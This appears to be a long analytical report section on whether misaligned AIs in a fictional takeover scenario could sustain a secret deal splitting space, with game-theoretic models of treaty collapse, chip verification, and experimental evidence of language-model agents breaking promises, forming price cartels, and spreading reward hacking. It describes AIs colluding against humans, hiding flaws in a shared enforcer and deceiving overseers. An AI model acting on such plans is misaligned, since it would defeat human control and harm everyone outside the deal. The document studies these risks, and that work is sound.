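Culp's objection about separating an AI's values from its network applies mainly to a merged successor. Culp thinks there is about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. Agent-4 has a related problem in *AI 2027*, because it can't tell which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals. It avoids the question by telling Agent-5 to protect Agent-4. Two AIs could similarly tell a joint successor to protect both of them and give each a share of resources, but the successor would then be enforcing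 a fixed split.

A policing enforcer needs a written list of who may use which resources and which weapons are forbidden, not a copy of anyone's values. The parties can write that list themselves, so this is the more realistic design for AIs that need a deal quickly, even though it gives up some of the gains from merging.

The stronger side might also plant a flaw that the weaker side can't find, since it is better at hiding and spotting flaws. This would reverse the replacement argument. Suppose A has strength 2, B has strength 1, and A secretly controls every copy of Consensus-1. When each side has replaced 30% of its systems, A has 2.3 and B has 0.7. When they have replaced everything, A has all 3. The danger from a hidden flaw is therefore greatest at the end of the changeover, when B can no longer resist, rather than at the start, as with open defection.

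As a precaution, the weaker side could build the enforcer and the stronger side could inspect it, so that the more skilled side does the checking. The stronger side would then have to accept a less sophisticated design. The 50/25/25 deal has a further problem, because two of the three builders, Agent-4 and Deep-2, are already allies. They could agree on a flaw and help each other hide it from Elara-3.

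Careful work on a jointly built AI takes time, and Culp points out that a long project could make human overseers suspicious or let someone else develop a more capable AI first. The treaty in the 50/25/25 scenario deals with the risk of a more capable rival by halting AI development everywhere. It also gives the AIs a public reason to build an enforcer, so they have to hide only part of its purpose. But they still need nearly a year to make enough chips, and for most of that time Consensus-1 is too weak to enforce anything by itself.

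## What if the deal depends on a treaty between governments?

Until Consensus-1 runs on enough chips, the AIs' secret 50/25/25 split of space depends on a public arms control treaty, because only governments can close datacenters and install new chips. Most of those governments don't know the split exists. If the treaty fails, the split fails too, an outcome Veld also considers plausible.

### The treaty's terms and timetable

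The United States, China and the few other countries with enough computing power to undermine a pause in AI development sign the treaty at the end of 2027. The AIs expect making enough treaty-compliant chips to take nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty relies on crude measures that inspectors can check by sight.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. In the datacenters that stay open, they cut the high-speed cables between chips, which makes it impossible to train AIs there. |
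| The next few months | Large datacenters get tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is training an AI. The limits on cables end. |
| Spring | The first treaty-compliant chips arrive and Consensus-1 starts running. Datacenters gradually reopen, but the ban on AI research continues. |
| End of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. A speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. |

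Intelligence agencies search for hidden computing power, which they hope to keep below 5% of the world's total. The United States also carries out mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from making more biological weapons.

Because only about 10% of the world's computing power would still be running legally, a hidden 5% would be half as much as all the legal chips combined. The hidden chips would also still have their cables, so in those first months their owner would have the only chips in the world that could train a better AI.

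### Waiting or striking

If the treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each month, its chance of lasting a year is 0.97¹², or about 69%. With a monthly risk of 1% it would be 89%, and with 5% it would be 54%.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% of space between them if the treaty lasts. Suppose that if it fails, they still have a 5% chance of taking over. If s is the chance that the treaty lasts, waiting is worth

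0.75s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.7s.

Striking now gives them a 10% chance of winning everything, so they should wait if s is above 0.05/0.7, or about 7%. This threshold is low because waiting would, at worst, reduce their chance of a takeover from 10% to 5%. A side with a 60% chance of winning by striking now has much more to lose, and should wait only if s is above 0.55/0.7, or about 79%.

| Chance of winning by striking now | Chance of the treaty lasting must be above | Highest monthly risk worth accepting |
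|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 20% |
| 30% | 36% | 8% |
| 60% | 79% | 2% |

If the treaty has a 3% risk of collapsing each month, the side with a 60% chance of winning should strike at once. But if that side waited and the treaty survived five months, the treaty would have an 81% chance of lasting the remaining seven, and the side should keep waiting. The treaty is therefore most fragile at the start, provided that nobody uses the pause to get stronger.

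Elara-3's side has different reasons to wait. In the earlier example where Earth was worth twice as much as space, war was worth 180 to this side and the deal 225. If a later war would go no worse than one now, it loses nothing by giving the treaty a chance. But suppose Agent-4 secretly rearmed during the pause, and the chance of Elara-3's side winning fell from 90% to 70%. War after a failed treaty would then be worth 140, so Elara-3's side should wait only if the treaty has at least a 47% chance of lasting.

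All this covers only the first year, but nobody receives territory in space for decades. A monthly risk of 0.1% over thirty years leaves a 70% chance of survival, about the same as a monthly risk of 3% over one year. Consensus-1 therefore has to remove nearly all the risk once it takes over.

### How doubt feeds on itself

A government that expects the treaty to fail has good reason to prepare for that, for example by hiding chips or building weapons. If other governments discover or suspect this, they trust the treaty less and start preparing too.

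Suppose two equally strong sides will each get 50 of 100 units if the treaty lasts a year. If it collapses, they fight a war that destroys 60 units. A side that has secretly prepared for war wins 90% of the time against one that hasn't. If both or neither have prepared, each side wins half the time. Preparations may be discovered, so the monthly risk of collapse is 1% if neither side prepares, 3% if one does and 4% if both do. The table shows how many units a side can expect.

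| | The other side doesn't prepare | The other side prepares |
|---|---|---|
| This side doesn't prepare | 46.6 | 35.9 |
| This side prepares | 45.7 | 38.4 |

Each side does best to trust the treaty if the other trusts it, and to prepare if the other prepares. When both prepare, each is about eight units worse off than if both had trusted the treaty, but neither gains by stopping alone. A side that isn't sure what the other is doing does better to prepare if it thinks there is more than a 26% chance that the other is already preparing.

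In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready for a takeover throughout, and Elara-3 knows it. The table implies that Elara-3's side should prepare as well. Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller points out that leaders may launch a preventive attack because of what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong.

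Mueller also notes that some preparations, such as making AI infrastructure harder to damage, give a country little extra power to attack and should therefore cause less alarm. This reasoning works between governments, but less well between a government and AI systems. If the United States quietly stockpiled vaccines and air filters, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would lose bargaining power and could reasonably conclude that it was preparing to drop the deal.

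### What could bring the treaty down

The total risk can be high even if no single cause is very likely. If four independent causes each have a 0.75% chance of ending the treaty in a given month, the total risk for that month is about 3%.

One is the economic cost. Before the treaty, companies used 13% of the world's AI computing power to serve users and most of the rest for purposes such as research. A 90% shutdown could therefore reduce the computing power available to users by as little as about a quarter, if everything still running served them. In the scenario, companies ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, the economy is in disarray, and some people discuss leaving the treaty. All three AIs advise their governments to stay in. Ordinary treaties don't have such persuasive defenders, but if one of the AIs changed its mind, it could use the same influence to end the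 treaty.

Elections are another danger. The United States votes for a president in November 2028, just as Consensus-1 is approaching or passing half of the world's chips. A new president would take office too late to stop it easily, but a candidate who promised to leave the treaty could frighten the other parties months earlier. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that rivals may not believe even a sincere promise by the United States not to destroy them with powerful AI, because leaders change and the same leader may want different things after gaining more power. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

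Some countries may also stay outside the treaty. More than a dozen governments run Agent-4, but only those with a lot of computing power have to sign. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States and China stopped AI development without enforcing a global ban, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that already have Agent-4 would need less time, because it is a superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 has its own reasons to discourage them, but some of its leaked copies are working for criminal groups.

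Finally, people might discover the secret terms. Only the highest levels of the US government know that the treaty also divides up space. Suppose 50 officials know, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. The chance of a leak is then 45% within a year and nearly 100% within ten. In the same story, a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4. If China's leaders learned in mid-2028 that Deep-2 had betrayed them and claimed half of space for itself, they would have strong reason to shut it down and leave the treaty. A leak ten years later might change nothing, because Consensus-1 would already be in control.

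### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a chip treaty into three tasks: making sure known chips follow the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They ask how small a datacenter can get before each task becomes infeasible, and call this size the enforcement breaking point.

Treaty inspectors would fail first at finding hidden chips. Known chips are relatively easy to control, because inspectors can have a datacenter switched off if they can't tell what it is doing. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

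Satellites can usually spot a datacenter with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. A datacenter with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has much larger cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole datacenter fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One image classifier found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four of the smaller ones.

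Those figures hold only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the larger end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, the same share of hidden computing power that the agencies in the scenario hope not to exceed. Meeting that goal would be hard, and even then they could have missed ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

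The breaking point of 10,000 H100s is uncertain because it comes from one study of public satellite images. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially with help from whistleblowers and sales records. But the study ignores legal obstacles and assumes that each government enforces the rules honestly at home. It also omits what happens after someone detects cheating.

Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which that amount falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a dangerous training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, too few for a satellite to spot reliably. Their proposed treaty therefore also bans the research behind this trend. They think the ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens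 of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments can interview them and protect whistleblowers. In the 50/25/25 scenario, however, every copy of Agent-4 has those skills, and none is likely to inform on the others.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments may not want to let inspectors in, even if the inspectors know where the chips are. In an essay in the same collection as Mueller's, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so telling them apart would require inspectors to examine algorithms, data and plans. That could expose a country's military weaknesses and its companies' secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because visiting a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

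The first stage of the scenario's treaty mostly avoids this problem, because an inspector doesn't need to read code to see that a datacenter is switched off or that its cables have been cut. The problem grows as the datacenters reopen and inspectors have to work out what the chips are doing. Inspectors searching for biological weapons have the same problem from the first day, since a laboratory that makes viruses for a weapon can look much like one that studies them for a vaccine.

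Special hardware might let a country prove that it is following a treaty's rules without revealing anything else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed design in which a tamper-resistant case holds an AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. For example, the second processor could confirm that the chip hadn't taken part in a large training run, while keeping the owner's data private.

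Rivals would have to trust this hardware too. They could design it together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own checking processor, with the device working only when both processors agree. Inspectors would also test finished devices at random. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand tampered devices. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could scale up relatively quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. In the scenario, the builders have only a few months before the first chips come out, though superhuman AIs would help them.

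### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The second processor could report what the chip has done, so that other countries can respond to a violation. Or it could block anything the treaty forbids. Changing the rules would then require signatures from all or most of the parties. The scenario's treaty-compliant chips work by blocking, since they can run only Consensus-1.

Chips that block prohibited computations make it harder to leave the treaty suddenly, because a government can't rewrite the rules on its own chips. But if one country found a way around the restrictions, it could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted. If the chips only reported violations, all sides could abandon the limits as soon as they detected cheating. The cheating country would gain a smaller lead, but the race that followed would be very fast because everyone would still have large numbers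 of unrestricted chips.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare these cases. If both sides keep the treaty, each gets a payoff of 1. If one side breaks it, a race begins. The side that broke it first wins with probability w, and winning is worth V. There is also a probability c that the race ends in a catastrophe for both. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Each side therefore keeps the treaty if

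V(1 − c)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the treaty is stable as long as breaking it first gives a side less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50%, so the treaty could be stable in both cases.

The 50/25/25 deal would be much harder to keep. If Elara-3's side cared only about space, winning would be worth four times its share under the deal. With a 90% chance of winning, it would keep the treaty only if the risk of catastrophe were above 72%, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for war. A treaty that preserves the existing balance of power is easier to keep than one that requires the leading side to give up most of what it could win.

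The model also makes breaking a treaty look worse than it is, because it treats defeat by a rival country as equal to a catastrophe that ruins both. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would prefer losing to other humans over such a catastrophe.

### Proposals, but no treaty

No treaty like the one in the scenario exists in late 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed documents on how to enforce international limits on AI, and all eight are proposals. Four set limits on training, and the other four deal only with verification. Enforcement is likely to fail first at finding hidden chips, but the proposals focus more on controlling known ones.

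Scher and colleagues wrote one of the strictest proposed treaties. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than several leading open models have used, and would monitor runs above 10²². Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Satellites can reliably find only sites hundreds of times larger than that limit, so enforcement would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and other intelligence.

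The proposal also assumes that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips, so each needs to be able to investigate for itself. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if countries adopted it now, but say the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

The scenario's governments skip those steps and go from threats of nuclear war to a signed treaty in less than a month, partly because earlier investments in verification succeeded. Without those investments, the crude first stage would last longer, and the treaty could fail in any of the extra months. At a 3% monthly risk of failure, extending that stage from one year to two would lower the treaty's chance of surviving it from 69% to 48%.

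### Evidence from human peace agreements

Civil wars are a useful comparison because the sides have to disarm before they can trust each other. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that only 20% of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states in the same period. States can sign a peace treaty and keep their armies in case the other side cheats, but the sides in a civil war usually have to merge their forces into one, which leaves whoever disarms first defenseless.

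What made the difference was an outside power that promised to protect both sides while they disarmed.

| | Successful settlement | Military victory |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations but no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No negotiations | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organized armies of their own to disband. In almost every other negotiation, the parties raised fears about what would happen during disarmament. Robert Mugabe, who led the rebels in what is now Zimbabwe, said it had been vital that British and Commonwealth troops stood guard where the rebels assembled.

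Six cases are very few, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that are likely to work anyway. Walter also counts Sudan's 1972 agreement and Lebanon's 1976 agreement as successes, but Sudan returned to civil war in 1983 and Lebanon's fighting didn't end until 1990.

Larger studies of what happens after fighting ends also find that outsiders help. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, found that between 1989 and 1999, the presence of peacekeepers reduced the risk of another civil war by almost 70%. If a guarantor reduced the risk of a treaty's collapse by as much, a monthly risk of 3% would fall to about 1%, and the treaty's chance of lasting a year would rise from 69% to 89%. The result is more convincing because peacekeepers who come with the parties' consent tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. For the whole period from 1947 to 1999, however, the estimated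 reduction was only about 30% and could have been due to chance.

According to a later summary by Wall and Cortright, peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by 55% to 85% in Fortna's data on 94 cease-fires in 60 civil wars. *Interstate Peacekeeping* also reports a significant benefit after wars between states, which are a closer match for a treaty between governments. But Fortna found that signing a formal treaty had no statistically significant effect by itself in either period.

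At first, the scenario's treaty resembles an agreement between states, because each country keeps its army and could switch its chips back on. As Consensus-1 takes over, the treaty becomes more like a settlement ending a civil war, because the parties lose the means to defend themselves. According to Walter, disarming gradually doesn't solve this, because each side still reaches a point where it can't protect itself, and its opponent only has to wait until then.

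Consensus-1 is supposed to be the guarantor, but it starts running months after the scenario's governments shut down their datacenters. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, British troops were already in place when the rebels gathered to disarm. No other guarantor is available in the meantime. Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs a stake in the outcome and enough force to punish either side. Nobody has enough force to punish both the United States and China.

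Two findings are more encouraging. In Fortna's data, small observer missions did at least as well as much larger missions that could use force. Inspectors from neutral countries might be useful even if they couldn't stop a violation, because they could show each side that the other was keeping its word. Walter found that agreements needed less outside protection when they left each side with some strength of its own. Sudan's settlement was backed only by a weak promise from Ethiopia's emperor, but it gave the south its own government and half the places in the army stationed there. A treaty that switched chips off without destroying them would similarly leave each country something to fall back on, though it would also make cheating quicker.

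The comparison with cease-fires is weakest after a deal fails. When a cease-fire breaks down, the survivors can negotiate another, and many countries have needed several attempts. If Agent-4 releases its viruses or Elara-3 becomes a superintelligence, there may be nobody left on the losing side to negotiate with.

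## Do today's AI agents keep their agreements?

The only direct evidence about deals between AIs comes from experiments with today's AI agents, which are language models that act on their own in games, simulated shops or software projects. In several of these experiments, agents make a promise and can then gain by breaking it.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game in which two agents often need each other's help. Both start in one corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the opposite corner, and neither has to beat the other. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same color. One player, Red, starts with 14 red chips, and the other, Blue, with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips, because the start and goal squares are green. A player who reaches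 the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. When the move comes, whoever made the promise can refuse to pay or may have run out of the right chips.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only Blue did. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the other models played each board once. Without contracts, the models failed to make an average of 32% of the payments they had promised.

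| Model | Promised payments that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% |
| Llama Scout | 53% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% |

Some of these failures were accidents, since the count includes players who had run out of chips. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a model promises something it cannot do. The partner is let down whether or not the failure was deliberate, but punishment deters only deliberate cheating.

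Even a fairly low failure rate is a problem for a deal with many steps. If each promise fails 23% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row hold is about 7%. At a 1% failure rate, the chance that a hundred in a row hold is 37%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, with up to eight turns of discussion. They tried three kinds:

- In a coded trading contract, the agents agree on which squares each will pay for. Another model turns their agreement into a short machine-readable list, and both agents have to accept it. The game then takes the chips automatically. A player who can't pay immediately gets a score of zero.
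- In a natural-language trading contract, there is no list. The other model rereads the whole negotiation on every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- In a points contract, each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. The game transfers them at the end.

The coded trading contracts worked best. With them, the agents earned 89% of the highest possible joint score on average, compared with 77% without a contract. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

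Agents can already make promises in the game without contracts, so this comparison is close to one between enforcement and talk alone. The agents with contracts also had an extra round of negotiation, which could have helped them plan. But the agents with natural-language contracts had the same extra round and did worse than those with no contract, so the negotiation can't explain the improvement by itself.

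The natural-language contracts seem to have failed because the agents relied on them too much. Both kinds of trading contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two. Agents with coded contracts usually kept trading, making 3.0 further offers per game, while those with natural-language contracts made only 1.4. When agents with natural-language contracts turned down a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time. The 50/25/25 deal would have gaps too, because nobody can list every dispute that might come up in space over several decades, so its parties would need to keep negotiating after signing.

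Enforcement also didn't guarantee that both sides gained. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves. It keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70, while Blue is stuck and scores nothing. If Red supplies a chip for one of Blue's moves, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75. If Blue also supplies chips for two of Red's moves, Red gets 75 and Blue 65, so both do better than alone. Without contracts, no model found a deal that left both players better off on any of the 40 boards of this kind. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's.

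Points contracts were often one-sided. On 39% of the boards where only Blue needed help, just one player was promised any points. When Red used a take-it-or-leave-it offer on these boards, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. This fits bargaining theory, which predicts that a side with a better fallback outcome can demand more.

The game's software moved the chips, and players could not switch it off, attack it or take their chips elsewhere. The experiment therefore measures how much a working enforcer helps. Consensus-1 would still have to be built, and it would have to stop parties that might be able to fight it.

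### Promises with nothing behind them

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested promises that nobody enforced. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six games for three to five players. The prompt told each model what it and the others had publicly promised. The model then chose its move in private. It played only once, so it had no reputation to protect.

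On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 68.2%. Group size made almost no difference.

Only some of these broken promises hurt other players. In one game, a bar is fun only if fewer than half of the players go. If all five promise to stay home and one goes anyway, that player gains $10 and the others lose nothing. In another game, five diners split a bill equally. If they all keep a promise to order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one orders the expensive dish instead, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others come out only $1.80 ahead each.

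Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The second figure is more relevant to a deal over resources, where one side's gain is usually another's loss.

In a shared-fishery game, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the players catch more than three fish each on average. To save the lake, agents often caught fewer fish than they had promised. But they sometimes caught too many and destroyed a lake that would have survived if they had kept their promises.

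The researchers chose the promises, and some were bad ideas from the start. A model has less reason to keep a promise it didn't choose, so the 56.6% figure may be too high for deals that agents negotiate themselves.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents make their own promises in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five played the same kinds of games for 10 rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it planned to announce. It then made its announcement, heard the others' and acted. The researchers tested three models in 126 setups, with 20 trials of each.

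How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (shared restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 61.9% (finding a volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishery) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

The joint project gives players a reason to keep their agreement, because everyone's reward depends on whoever works least. In the version with dollar payoffs from the earlier experiment, if all the players promise full effort, one who does a unit less work saves $2 but loses $3, so keeping the promise is the better choice even in a single round. By contrast, a diner who promises to order the cheap dish has an incentive to break the promise.

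Repeating the game led the models to keep more of their promises in some cases. When the players could contribute to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke 97% to 100% of their promises in the first round. By the last few rounds, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises had fallen as low as 1% and Claude's to 8%. This is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts. But GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90% of its promises about the restaurant bill, and in the volunteer game its rate rose from 10% to more than 30% as it learned that others would volunteer.

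These rates measure honesty rather than cooperation, so an agent that announces it will order the expensive dish and then does so has kept its promise. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises in this game, yet each averaged almost the full $3, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises about as often but ended up with only $2 each, because they all ordered the expensive dish.

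The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether models break promises on purpose. In the one-shot games, Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models tested, most of that reasoning showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken. In the repeated-game setups with the most lying, more than 90% of the broken promises were already in the agent's private plan. One likely reason is that the repeated games asked for the plan and the announcement separately, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

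Mixing models caused a different problem. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk, so some consistently earned more than others. Shi and colleagues found that these earnings gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In the 50/25/25 scenario, Elara-3 comes from a different company than its partners and might take a draft term as a commitment when Agent-4 sees it as an opening bid. The three AIs would be much better than today's agents at noticing such a misunderstanding, but they would still need to agree in advance on which statements were binding.

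### Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises

In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers and negotiate freely before moving their troops. In 2022, Meta built an AI called Cicero to play the game, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Cicero learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase.

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without being built for it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked their promises over eight games per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi K2 the largest (51.2%). Promises to support another player or to join an attack failed most often. GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether players had broken them. It also counted failures to act as broken promises, so some of these cases may be due to poor play.

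Deception is a normal part of Diplomacy, so these rates are probably weak evidence of how the same models would behave in an ordinary business deal. Models that gained the upper hand increasingly saw all the other players as enemies, which is more relevant because a weaker party to a long-term deal has to fear the same change in a partner that pulls ahead.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. Each model signaled what it would do before acting. Claude and GPT-5.2 followed their signals 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. The same habits could affect whether a model keeps a deal, although a signal isn't an agreement, and a country that threatens to attack and then attacks is also being consistent.

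Claude was reliable while the crisis was mild. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70% of Claude's mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. In their immediate ratings, opponents judged Claude "highly credible" 51% of the time and "not credible" only 8% of the time. An opponent who predicted Claude's later actions from its early record would have been badly wrong.

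In one scenario, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns doing less than it had threatened. On the last turn, it launched a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into an all-out nuclear war. This is only one game, but it fits the theory that restraint is hardest to sustain when there is no next round.

### Price agreements between rival shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AIs run businesses, gives each model $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, and some have formed price cartels this way, agreeing not to undercut one another. Each member can gain by secretly lowering its prices, and many resource deals have the same weakness.

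The models' willingness to collude changed quickly during 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported five competitive games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. It went ahead despite noting that this was "technically collusion". Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

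Claude Opus 5 also made price agreements and often broke them. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT and one for Moonshot's Kimi. These counts don't show what share of its truces each model broke. Opus 5 had many chances to break an agreement, since it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games.

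In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three newer models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. But in other business dealings, Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

A price cartel is the closest everyday parallel to AIs making a secret deal at humans' expense, because customers pay the higher prices. It is therefore good news that newer models refuse to join one. But their refusal is little evidence of whether they would keep a deal they had accepted, and their treatment of suppliers isn't encouraging. These results come from a handful of games, and a finding about one model can quickly go out of date, as the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 shows.

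### Cheating that spreads between agents

A deal between AIs would depend on many copies of each one following the deal's rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how rule-breaking spreads in groups of AI agents, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

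Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to 2. But a warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

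Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but in networks where honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds.

The cheating habit didn't always last. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on what is in the agent's current context, which makes it easier to undo than a change to the model itself.

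Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

These results suggest that catching a violation of a shared rule isn't enough if other agents can still see the violation and learn from it. That could matter for Consensus-1, which would run as a huge number of copies. If one copy let a violation pass and the others saw this, they might start to treat it as allowed. Copies could instead warn each other before any of them had accepted a violation.

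The experiments provide much less evidence about bargained deals. None of the agents had negotiated the rule or received anything for accepting it. Cheating didn't take resources from another agent, and nobody could retaliate. The agents also had to choose between obeying the rule and passing the test, whereas a good deal makes keeping it worthwhile.

Vaid's agents copied cheating by teammates who posed no threat to them. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat accepted gave the agents both permission and a working method. Rival AIs might react to a violation for the same reasons, and they may also fear being the next victim. The experiments don't measure how strongly AIs would react to such a threat.

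### From assigned goals to lasting ones

In most of these experiments, the prompt gave the models their goal. In their one-shot games, Shi and colleagues told each model that it was "an agent in a strategic game" and should maximize its payout. A model that broke a promise there may have been following instructions. Agent-4, by contrast, would break a promise because it wanted the extra resources itself. Running the same games without the instruction to maximize a payout would help show how much of the cheating comes from the models' own tendencies rather than obedience.

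That prompt also makes it obvious that the situation is artificial. Models may lie more freely when they think they are playing a game, as people do in poker. They may also behave better when they suspect someone is testing their honesty. The stakes were points or simulated dollars, so there is no direct evidence of how a model would act if it could gain permanent control of something it valued.

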